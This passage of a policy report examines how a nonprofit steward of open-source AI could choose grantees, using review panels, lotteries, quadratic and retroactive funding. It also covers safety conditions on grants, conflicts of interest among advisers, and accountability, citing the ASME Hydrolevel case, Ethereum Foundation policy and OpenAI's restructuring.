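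The OpenAI Foundation's eligibility rules would suit a steward less well. The foundation excludes fiscally sponsored projects, which operate under another charity's legal status. Many open-source projects do this because they are too small to run their own charity. The fund's 2025 rules also excluded intermediaries, organisations that would pass the money on to others (OpenAI, 2025). In 2026 the foundation admitted some of them, partly to reach grassroots groups that have trouble getting money from large funders, but it monitors them more closely and does not give them unrestricted money.

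The process at a16z is much more private. Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, name eight recipients and describe their work, but not how the firm chose them or what it paid. They do say that the money is "not an investment". A private firm can spend its own money as it likes, so a16z can back unusual people whom a committee might reject, such as Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher who explores the limits of AI systems. Other recipients build benchmarks, which buyers can use to compare products from companies that a16z invests in. A steward that promises neutrality would need to explain choices like these.

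### How much reviewers agree

Most grantmakers rely on expert panels, whose members often disagree. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using the agency's usual process. They found essentially no agreement between reviewers who scored the same application. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the study shows that experts struggle to rank good proposals, not that they can't recognise bad ones.

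Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke found a similar pattern in 2011 among 2,705 Australian proposals for health research. They used the variation in panel members' scores to estimate how often each proposal would have won funding if the scores had shifted slightly by chance. About 9% would always have won, 61% never would have, and 29% would have won only some of the time.

Reviewers' scores give some indication of how well a project will do. In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 NIH grants, Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that projects with better scores later produced more publications, citations and patents, even after allowing for the applicants' past records. But they could study only funded projects. Nobody has comparable evidence for grants to open-source AI projects, which are usually smaller and easier to inspect because the code is public.

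A steward should therefore trust a panel to pick out the best and worst applications, but not to put the middle ones in order.

### Drawing lots among the middle group

Suppose a steward has 200 applications and money for 30 awards. The panel agrees that 15 are outstanding and 125 are too weak or fail a safety check. It can't tell which of the other 60 are better. The steward funds the 15 outstanding applications and picks 15 more at random from the 60, so each of those 60 has a 25% chance.

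If three reviewers instead spent two more hours each on every one of the 60, they would use 360 hours to produce a ranking that might be mostly noise. Reviewers with little else to go on can also favour famous universities or people they know without noticing, and the draw avoids this bias.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some exploratory grants by lottery since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries to break ties. In a survey of applicants to the New Zealand scheme, 63% accepted a lottery for those grants, but only 40% wanted one for other kinds. People seem more willing to accept a lottery when the awards are small and the ideas are hard to judge.

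Each team should get only one entry in the draw. If a team had three versions of its project in the pool of 60, its chance of winning at least once would rise from 25% to about 58%. The steward should also publish the numbered list of entries beforehand and take its random numbers from a source it doesn't control, such as a named future draw of a national lottery.

Lotteries also help a steward learn whether its grants work. The 15 teams that won and the 45 that lost differ only by chance, so a later gap between them is evidence of the grants' effect. One round is too small to show much. If 40% of the losing projects were still active two years later, the winners' rate would have to be about 30 percentage points higher or lower for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With four similar rounds combined, a gap of about 15 points would be enough.

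### Quadratic funding and fake donors

Under quadratic funding, small donations from the public decide how a larger pool of money is shared. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018, and Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, has run many rounds. To find a project's target, the organiser adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the sum:

target = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

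If 100 people give $10 each, the target is (100 × √10)², or $100,000. The donors have given $1,000, so the pool adds $99,000. If one person gives $1,000, the target is (√1,000)², or $1,000, and the pool adds nothing. This method is appealing because a tool that many people value a little gets far more support than one with a single rich donor, and no panel has to judge either tool.

The formula also rewards fraud. Someone with $1,000 can open 100 accounts, give $10 from each to their own project and collect the same $99,000. Splitting a fixed sum evenly among *n* accounts multiplies the target by *n*.

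The matching pool is limited, so organisers shrink every project's match in proportion, which reduces the gain from fraud but doesn't remove it. Suppose the pool holds $100,000 and honest projects qualify for $900,000 in matching money. The fraud adds $99,000 to the claims, so each project gets about 10 cents for every dollar it claims. The fraudster takes about $9,900 from the honest projects' share and gets the original $1,000 back. The scheme is profitable as long as each fake account costs less than about $99 to create. Identity checks raise that cost, but they also put off honest donors, and they cannot stop 100 real people from agreeing to support one another's projects.

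Even without cheating, quadratic funding would be a poor way to fund safety work, because donors support tools they know and use, and a test for dangerous abilities mostly protects people who have never heard of it. A steward could use quadratic funding for a small share of its budget, to find popular tools that its panel has overlooked.

### Optimism's retroactive rounds

Retroactive funding pays for work after it has proved useful. Optimism, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, has run the largest programme of this kind, paying in its own OP token:

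| Round | Tokens | Projects paid | What voters judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2023 | 10 million | 195 | Projects |
| Third, ended January 2024 | 30 million | 501 | Projects |
| Fourth, 2024 | 10 million | 207 | Measures of impact |

The third round paid out tokens then worth roughly $100 million. Much of it went to software tools, teaching and other work that earns little in the market. But about 145 voters had to consider more than 600 projects, far more than anyone could study properly. Well-known projects had an advantage, and applicants had good reason to campaign for votes. Nearly four-fifths of the projects received something, so the round did little to separate valuable work from the rest.

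For the fourth round, Optimism limited eligibility to projects that run on its network and its partner networks. Voters chose how much weight to give to measures such as users and transactions, and a formula calculated the payments. This made the voters' task manageable, but it ignored benefits that those measures don't capture and gave projects a reason to inflate their numbers. An AI steward that paid by downloads would create the same incentive, and a simple program can download a model thousands of times.

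The rounds show that an organisation can pay hundreds of projects this way. Optimism couldn't tell from them whether the prospect of payment led people to do more useful work, because it had no comparison group of similar projects that could not win. Retroactive funding also arrives too late for developers who can't afford to work unpaid.

A more serious objection to retroactive grants is that they can reward risky AI releases that do more harm than good on average. Suppose releasing a model has a 90% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 10% chance of doing $20 million of harm. On average, the release does $1.1 million of net harm. But if a steward pays $300,000 for releases that turn out well and nothing for the others, the developer can expect $270,000 on average and bears none of the harm. A steward should therefore pay retroactively only for work that was sensible when the developer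 did it, such as maintaining a widely used library, and exclude releases that skipped the steward's safety tests, even if those releases turned out well.

### Safety conditions and control of the project

| Condition | How long it lasts | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Run agreed tests and publish all results | Until release | The developer |
| Keep the funded version open | Permanently, for that version | The developer, for later versions |
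| Respond to reports of security flaws | A year after release, with money set aside | The developer |
| Delay release if the model exceeds an agreed danger score | 60 days, unless renewed | An independent panel |
| Get approval for new maintainers or features | As long as the steward likes | The steward |

The first three conditions require a developer to do something specific without changing the project's direction, but the last gives the steward control over that direction. A fair test is whether the developer can meet a condition without asking the steward to approve a later choice. Requiring grantees to use the sister company's framework would also be inappropriate, because it serves the steward's interests instead of the public's.

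Delaying a dangerous release is the difficult case because it takes a decision away from the developer. A delay is easier to defend if the contract states the test and the score that would trigger it before work begins, and if the members of the panel that decides neither write standards nor choose grantees. The delay should lapse unless the panel renews it in writing, with reasons. A general power to veto releases could create legal trouble in Europe, where responsibility under the Cyber Resilience Act depends partly on who controls a product's releases.

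The payment schedule matters more than the threat of a lawsuit, because few stewards would sue a team of three. If the third of four equal payments depends on the test results, the steward still holds half the grant when the team most wants to publish. The steward should pay for the testing separately so that the team has no reason to economise on it.

The steward loses most of its leverage once it makes the last payment, so it needs to keep paying for long-lasting duties. For example, it could pay $10,000 over the year after release while the team answers reports of flaws. People who fork the project can still ignore the conditions. The steward can't solve that through the licence, because a licence that restricted harmful uses would no longer meet the usual definition of open source.

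The Sentient Foundation has promised not to restrict a project's future development, so it has less freedom than most funders to attach conditions to its grants. It could still require tests before a funded release, because they concern the work it is paying for. A duty that continued for years after the release would be hard to reconcile with the promise unless applicants knew about it from the start.

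Standards will sometimes change during a grant. The steward should apply the version in force when the developer signed, and offer extra money if it wants the developer to meet a newer one. A developer who objects to a change should be able to return the unspent money and carry on without the steward.

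## Managing conflicts of interest among staff, reviewers and advisers

A conflict of interest is a private stake that could sway someone's judgement when they act on behalf of others. Keeping the standards committee separate from the grants panel does little good if people on both own shares in the same start-up. A steward can write rules about such stakes into its staff contracts, but volunteers and part-time advisers, who usually have their main jobs elsewhere, do much of the work.

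### Four kinds of adviser

An adviser may only lend a well-known name to an organization's website, or may help decide which models pass a safety test. Outsiders can't tell which from a title like the Sentient Foundation's "ambassadors and advisors".

| Role | What the person may do | What the person owes the steward |
|---|---|---|
| Ambassador, who lends a name | Speak publicly about the steward's aims | Publish any pay, and any ties to companies the steward funds or judges |
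| Adviser | Answer questions and comment on drafts, without a vote | The same, and state relevant ties with each piece of advice |
| Grant reviewer | Score applications | Declare ties to applicants and their competitors before reading anything, and not apply in that round |
| Standards drafter | Propose text and vote on it | Keep a full entry in a public register, and give no private rulings on what the standard means |

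Ambassadors have the least authority, but their appointment can still mislead people. If a well-known safety researcher appears on the homepage, readers may assume the researcher has checked the steward's work. The steward should therefore publish each ambassador's letter of appointment, which should set out what the ambassador may decide and when the role ends.

### Why unpaid advisers can have large stakes

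An adviser who takes no money from the steward may still gain from its decisions. The adviser's employer may sell a model that needs the safety mark, or the adviser may own shares or tokens. The start-up in the earlier example is worth $20 million if it passes a safety test and $4 million if it fails, so an unpaid adviser's 0.5% stake would be worth $80,000 more if it passes.

Grants that an adviser hopes to receive are harder to spot than existing ones, because the adviser has nothing to declare yet. The steward can ask advisers whether they or their laboratories expect to apply for a grant within the next two years.

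People without a vote also need watching for conflicts of interest. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies of the outside committees that advise the agency. The evidence on whether members' financial ties were linked to their votes was mixed. But members of the public who spoke at the meetings were consistently more likely to speak in favour if they had financial ties, with odds 3 to 6.1 times as high as for speakers without ties. If half of the speakers without ties were favourable, 75% to 86% of those with ties would be.

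Companies may pay people who already like their products, so the money may not have changed anyone's opinion. Even so, the committee hears a biased selection of opinions, and a steward would miss this bias if it checked only voting members for conflicts of interest.

### How two volunteers used a boiler code against a competitor

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that 46 US states had adopted by 1982. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when it lost an important customer to a newcomer, Hydrolevel, in early 1971. Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake.

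John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay met the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's staff routinely forwarded such questions to Hardin, so he answered one he had helped to write. He treated the reply as "unofficial", which meant the rest of the subcommittee did not have to see it. A staff member signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery.

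The reply warned that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. That doesn't follow, because mounting the device higher could compensate for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel complained in 1972. James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, reported its view to the main committee. The committee conceded that the code did not forbid delays but added a warning that James had suggested. After the *Wall Street Journal* covered the story in 1974, ASME investigated, did not discover James's part in the letter and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. His part became public in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold everything, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

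Five justices held that ASME was liable even if it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. They reasoned that the volunteers appeared to speak for ASME, that its reputation gave their words force, and that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. A sixth justice agreed with the result on narrower grounds. The three dissenters replied that ASME received at least 20,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone and might protect itself by no longer answering them. They also thought the outcome unfair. The trial court had ordered ASME to pay $7.5 million, which the appeals court sent back for recalculation, while the companies behind the scheme had settled for $800,000.

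The Court did not rule on honest interpretations with a reasonable safety basis, so the case is no reason for a steward to withhold a genuine safety finding.

James's volunteer work was valuable to his employer. A 1973 internal memo credited him with getting code-writing bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products" and linked this strategy to a market share above 70%.

Barring James from the decision would not have stopped the scheme, because the letter carried someone else's name and Hardin answered it. Hardin also had a tie, since the conglomerate ITT controlled his employer and bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. A steward should ask who helped to draft each question, have two people without ties answer it, and publish the answer. ASME later began publishing its answers, and some reviews for publication revealed technical errors.

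### The Ethereum Foundation and EigenLayer

The Ethereum Foundation had no formal conflict-of-interest policy until 2024. That May, the crypto trader Jordan Fish publicly asked Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, about researchers who took "life-changing" payments to advise projects built on the network. Fish's example was EigenLayer, which lets people who have pledged ether to secure Ethereum use the same ether to secure other networks.

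The next day, 19 May, Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, disclosed that he had become an adviser to the Eigen Foundation. His tokens were worth millions of dollars over three years, possibly more than everything else he owned. His colleague Dankrad Feist soon disclosed a similar role.

In The Block's *Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake discloses advisor role at Eigen Foundation* (2024), Drake pledged to study only the risks of EigenLayer, stay out of its marketing, and quit if it acted against Ethereum's interests. He also pledged to put the proceeds into Ethereum projects, as investments or donations. He added that only three of the Ethereum Foundation's more than 300 people had formal ties to EigenLayer, but this is a weak defence because a few senior researchers can have a lot of influence. His pledge about the proceeds was more substantial, though any investments would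 have given him a stake in other projects.

On 24 May the Ethereum Foundation's executive director, Aya Miyaguchi, acknowledged that "relying on culture and individual judgment has not been sufficient", according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says it's working to address potential conflicts of interest* (2024). She promised to speed up work on a formal policy.

Both researchers announced on 2 November that they had given up their EigenLayer roles. The Defiant's *Ethereum Foundation Researchers Resign From EigenLayer* reports that Drake had left in September, before he received any tokens. He also promised to refuse all future advisory roles and angel investments (personal investments in young companies), which went further than the foundation's new policy.

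The Ethereum Foundation published that policy six days later in its *Report* (2024). It revised the rules after their first year, and the current version is in its *Conflict of Interest Policy*.

| | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easily sold crypto assets other than ether | Report investments above $500,000 | Same |
| Outside work | Report it first; review above $25,000 a year | Same, if the pay is easy to sell and value |
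| Pay in hard-to-sell assets of unknown value | Banned, with rare exceptions | Case-by-case review |
| Angel investments | Review each one; limits of $100,000 each and $400,000 a year | Report first; review above $10,000; no upper limit listed |
| Who reviews | Leadership, the person's team lead, legal and personnel staff | The same, plus other staff serving one-year terms |

Version 1.0 would probably have ruled out the EigenLayer roles, which paid in locked tokens. Under version 1.1, the review group considers how closely the outside work relates to the person's job and whether it would greatly benefit Ethereum. Drake had argued that his role would do so by giving him "a front-row seat" to the risks. The foundation can still refuse such a role, but it no longer bans them by default.

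The $500,000 threshold also misses conflicts of interest among people with less money. A researcher with $450,000 of their $500,000 savings in one token does not have to report it. A steward could instead require people to report any holding above $50,000 or 5% of their wealth, whichever is lower.

Some critics blamed low pay. Péter Szilágyi, a former lead developer, said he had earned about $625,000 over six years. He called the situation a breeding ground for conflicts of interest, according to Crypto News Australia's *Ex-Geth Lead Accuses Ethereum Foundation of Inner Circle Control, Questions Vitalik’s Influence*. Better pay might stop people from taking small side jobs, but few nonprofits could compete with tokens worth millions.

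Companies that want to reward researchers could pay into a shared fund instead of paying them directly, so that the money reaches the companies' critics as well as their supporters. One such fund, the Protocol Guild, supported 181 Ethereum developers and had distributed more than $20 million by November 2024, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum Foundation Reveals Conflict Of Interest Policy*.

In October 2025 Feist left to join Tempo, a blockchain being built by the payments company Stripe and the investment firm Paradigm. DL News' *Ethereum Foundation under fire after top researcher leaves for Stripe’s ‘corpo-chain’ Tempo* reports that he would continue to advise the foundation. Blockworks' *Ethereum reckons with Dankrad Feist’s move to Tempo* reports his suggestion that Tempo's open-source work could flow back to Ethereum. But Tempo may also compete with Ethereum for users. The foundation's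 policy does not cover grantees or "certain advisory roles", so it may not apply to Feist as an adviser.

### What experiments show about disclosure

Most conflict policies begin with disclosure, on the theory that people who know about a stake will allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested that theory with jars of coins. They divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's written suggestion, and earned more for accurate estimates. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones, and told only some of the estimators about the conflict. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation gives the results:

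| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, raising it by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict set their estimates about $2.50 further from the advice, though that difference could be due to chance. Their average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates varied so much that the typical error grew.

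One weakness is that students generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using Pittsburgh house prices. Participants had better information and kept the same partner for four rounds. Disclosure affected what each side earned in much the same way as it had with the jars.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest may make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel less guilty about bias once they have given a warning.

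Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. On a ferry from Long Island, Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain had a man offer passengers $5 for completing a survey, then let them swap the $5 for a lottery worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it. When he also admitted that he would get a bonus if they did, 42% chose it, although they trusted him less. Members of a grants panel could feel similar pressure when a colleague declares a tie to an applicant and then praises them. Members should submit their scores in writing before anyone speaks.

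Other researchers have found that disclosure helps under some conditions, and Cain and Banker (2020) summarise the main replies in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found less bias when advisers had reputations to protect and their audience learned the true values afterwards. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure reduced bias when investors could punish bad advice. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where people expected advisers to put clients first, but increased bias where they expected self-interest.

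Cain and Banker answer that these experiments often made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so advice outside it had to be a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the penalty was also certain once an investor asked for it. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe it is best, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. Cain is defending his own work, since he helped run the original experiments, but the distinction is a good one. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also found that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers care about their reputations.

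Disclosure should work better for a steward's assessors than for its grant reviewers. If an assessor with a declared tie reports a false test result, someone else can repeat the test and expose it. But nobody can show that a score is wrong when a reviewer with a declared tie gives a friend's project eight out of ten instead of six.

The experiments are evidence against relying on disclosure alone. In them, the people who learned about a conflict could only discount the advice. A steward can also remove the adviser from the decision, but the steward needs disclosure to know when to do that.

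### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What the person does | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Declares the stake | Ambassadors and advisers without a vote | Others may not allow for it |
| Recusal | Withdraws from the decision | An occasional tie to one applicant | The panel may run short of members |
| Divestment | Sells or gives up the stake | Shares and tokens that are easy to sell | It can't remove a friendship or a day job |
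| Ban | Never takes the stake | Senior staff and standards drafters | Fewer people will accept the role |
| Cooling-off period | Waits before changing sides | People moving between the steward and companies | Hard to enforce |

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) notes that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. It also lists rules that led accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting. Separating roles in this way can remove a conflict that disclosure would only reveal.

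Recusal works only if the recused person does not see the application, attend the discussion or talk to colleagues about it beforehand. Recusal also suits only occasional conflicts. If a reviewer holds shares in a chip maker whose products 40 of 60 applicants use, the reviewer should sell the shares or leave the panel rather than be recused 40 times.

Locked tokens are hard to divest because the holder can't sell them for months or years. The steward would have to ask the holder to give up the right to them, as Drake in effect did by leaving before his tokens vested.

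A steward can't easily stop a former standards drafter from taking a company job, but for a year it could refuse to let that person represent the company in discussions of the standard they wrote. Likewise, new reviewers should not judge anyone who employed them in the past two years.

### When recusals leave a panel without a quorum

Suppose a grants panel has seven members and needs five present to decide. One member works for an applicant's competitor, another owns the applicant's tokens, and a third once supervised the applicant. Once all three withdraw, only four remain and the panel cannot act.

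How often this happens depends on how common conflicts are. The table assumes that each member's chance of a conflict is independent of the others'.

| Chance that a member has a conflict | Decisions blocked, seven members only | Decisions blocked, with two reserves who have no conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 35% | 3% |

At 20%, a panel with 60 applications would get stuck on about nine of them. In practice, conflicts tend to coincide, since an applicant that competes with one large AI company often competes with several. Reserves from those companies would have to withdraw along with the regular members, so the steward should recruit them from outside the field's main firms, for example from hospitals, universities, statistics offices and computer-security groups.

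Reducing the quorum to four would make it easier to meet, and a simple majority would still take three votes. But four members could split evenly, and when much of the panel has ties to a project, fewer people would be left to question it.

Reserve reviewers should receive the applications at the same time as everyone else, except any they have a tie to. They should step in following a published order, so that the chair can't pick a friendly one. The steward should also watch for applicants who try to disqualify a strict reviewer by offering them a paid role during the round, and should reject those applicants' applications.

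### The cost of excluding experts

Many people who know how to train a large model work for a company that sells one, or own shares in such a company. If a steward bars them all, its standards may include useless tests that any of them could have identified. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) argues that participation by people with a stake in a standard is ethical and valuable when the committee balances the interests, everyone discloses them fully, and members act in good faith.

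The mixed evidence on FDA committee members gives this argument some support, because it suggests that a financial tie doesn't reliably predict how an expert will vote. But several studies found that conflicts among members declined after a 2007 law, so the remaining ones may have been milder than those a steward would face without any rules. The Hydrolevel case also shows that good faith is hard to verify, since ASME's own investigation missed what James had done.

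A steward can use experts' knowledge without giving them a vote. An engineer from an affected company could explain in writing why a test fails, answer the panel's questions in public and leave before the panel decides. Someone with a different interest should have a chance to reply, because the FDA evidence suggests that a panel may otherwise hear mostly from one side. This arrangement works well for technical claims that others can check, but less well when the panel has to rely on an expert's intuition.

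Sometimes the steward won't find anyone suitable without a conflict. It could then grant a conflicted person a waiver for one decision and publish the reason, the person's stake and the names of the organisations it asked for alternatives. It should never grant a waiver that lets someone judge their own employer's model.

### What a public register should show

For every adviser, reviewer, drafter and senior member of staff, the register should list:

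- their role, what they may decide, and when they started and will finish
- jobs, paid advisory posts and board seats over the past two years, including directorships of related companies
- relevant shares and tokens in broad bands, such as $10,000 to $50,000, with a note if a holding exceeds 5% of the person's wealth and the date when any locked tokens become available
- grants they have received from the steward, or plan to apply for
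- every recusal and waiver, with the decision it concerned
- the date on which they last confirmed the entry.

The steward can wait until the round ends to publish reviewers' entries in the register, so that applicants don't lobby the reviewers. It can keep relatives' names and exact holdings private, as long as the person who checks the register sees them.

Voluntary registers go out of date. Feist (2024) published a list of six advisory positions and two investments, which is more than most people reveal. But a copy from February 2026 was still dated May 2024 and still listed the EigenLayer role, 15 months after he announced he had left it. The Ethereum Foundation requires staff to update their disclosures every year, but they disclose to its leadership, so the public can't spot a missing entry.

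The checker should be someone outside the steward's staff who reports to the board's public-interest members. Before each grants round or vote on a standard, the checker would ask everyone involved to confirm their entries. Each year the checker would also compare a random fifth of the entries with company websites, grant records and public ownership records, then publish the number of errors. These checks won't catch every omission, because people can hold tokens in accounts that don't carry their names.

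If a panel member has hidden a conflict of interest, the steward should cancel that person's vote and have the panel decide again with a reserve member. Whoever investigates the conflict also needs the right to see emails and drafts, because ASME's investigators cleared everyone without finding out who had written the letter in question.

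## Making the steward answerable to outsiders

A public register can show outsiders that an adviser owns shares in a company the steward funds, but it gives them no way to act on it. A steward has no shareholders or voters who can replace its board, and many nonprofit boards choose their own successors. To hold a steward accountable, the people it affects need specific powers in its bylaws, its contracts or the law.

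### Five groups and four powers

Outsiders can hold a steward to account in four main ways: by getting information, appealing against a decision, removing its leaders, or leaving with a copy of the work. Few groups can do all four.

| Group | Information | Appeal | Removing leaders | Leaving by forking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity regulator | Can demand records | Can investigate and go to court | Can ask a court to remove directors | Doesn't apply |
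| Members | Accounts and some records | Whatever the bylaws allow | Yes, if they have votes | Can take their dues and engineers elsewhere |
| Maintainers | Technical discussions, seldom board papers | To the technical committee | Rarely | Yes, and they have the skills |
| Grantees | Their own contract and scores | Usually only against mistakes in procedure | No | Yes, but without further grants |
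| People affected by the models | Whatever the steward publishes | Usually none | No | In theory |

In the United States, the charity regulator is usually a state's attorney general. Members of the public generally can't sue a charity for straying from its purpose, even if it harms them, so the attorney general sues on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". One state office can't easily represent so many people, and regulators tend to act on misused assets rather than poor judgement. A steward that adopts a weak safety standard in good faith has probably broken no charity law.

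Switzerland gives outsiders a little more recourse. Since 2024, a foundation's beneficiaries, donors and creditors have had a legal right to complain to the state supervisor if they have an interest in the matter. People can use such a right only if they know where the foundation is registered. A grantee with a complaint about the Sentient Foundation could not tell from its launch announcement or homepage which regulator to write to.

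People affected by the models have the least power. A patient whose hospital uses a certified model may never have heard of the steward that certified it. The steward can set up a complaints procedure open to people who aren't members or grantees, and let patient or consumer groups complain on their behalf.

### Why a fork leaves the money, the name and the servers behind

An open licence covers only the code or weights. The steward holds its other assets under separate laws and contracts. Charity law requires the steward to use its money for its charitable purposes and leaves the board in charge of spending it, so donors can't normally demand it back. Trademark law lets the steward stop a fork from using the old name. Whoever holds the accounts keeps control of the servers and web addresses, as WP Engine found in the WordPress dispute.

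LibreOffice shows how much a fork has to rebuild. In 2010 many developers of OpenOffice, a free set of office programs, left because they distrusted its new owner, Oracle. They could take the code, but Oracle kept the name, so they chose a new one. They also set up their own servers and raised €50,000 from the public in eight days to establish a foundation. LibreOffice became by far the more active project, yet many people kept downloading OpenOffice because they knew the name.

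Developers who forked a safety programme could copy every test, but they would still have to persuade hospitals and legislators to accept the results.

A steward can make it easier for projects to leave by agreeing to the terms in advance. The Software Freedom Conservancy lets a departing project take its assets to another charity. A steward could promise that if two-thirds of a project's maintainers vote to leave, it will hand over the project's name, web address and unspent donations within 60 days. The recipient would normally have to be another charity. The vote should also need support from maintainers at two or more unrelated employers, or one company could use the promise to take a project private.

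### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation controls one developer, OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), so it is not a neutral steward. But it is the largest test so far of whether a nonprofit can oversee AI development on the public's behalf. OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its leading models, so outsiders can't fork them and depend entirely on the other three powers.

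In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would run charitable projects and no longer control the business. Outside groups objected, and the *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked California's attorney general to investigate, arguing that the nonprofit could no longer protect its charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said that an April 2025 petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions". By the time it responded, OpenAI had dropped the plan to remove the nonprofit from control, after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half.

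The two states let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025 in return for a set of promises. These are the main ones in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns |
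| Safety committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release, even one that the company's risk limits would allow |
| Committee chair | The chair stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least one more director serves only on the Foundation's board |
| Resources | The company provides staff and technology free; if they disagree, the Foundation's board decides how much is reasonable |
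| Public reports | The company reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year |
| Regulators | Foundation directors are available to meet the attorney general twice a year, and company executives quarterly |

The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a deal at the Foundation's expense.

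These terms are far stronger than those in the 2024 proposal, but they leave the nonprofit with less power than it had before the restructuring. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the change, says the nonprofit used to have management-level control of the whole business. Now its control is mostly limited to safety and choosing directors. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The rule about considering only the mission doesn't cover subjects such as lobbying.

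Full legal control had not been enough either. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Although the employees could not fork OpenAI's models, their threat to leave with the skills needed to build the next ones outweighed the board's legal power.

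### The safety committee and the overlapping boards

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. He said the committee had also caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody at the company had resisted.

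This is evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies have different legal structures but all settle conflicts in favour of financial interests. The two delays count against the strongest version of that claim, but it is hard to judge how much, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models they affected, how long they lasted or what worried the committee. The document that defines the committee's authority and the contract that gives it a right of approval over the company are also private.

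The Foundation has a large financial interest of its own. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) takes its ranking from *The New York Times*. If most of the $167 billion is OpenAI stock, a safety decision that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation well over $1 billion, about what it planned to spend on charitable work in a year.

Most of the Foundation's directors also have duties to the company. In July 2026 two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers. At that point Kolter was the only one of the ten Foundation directors not on the company's board.

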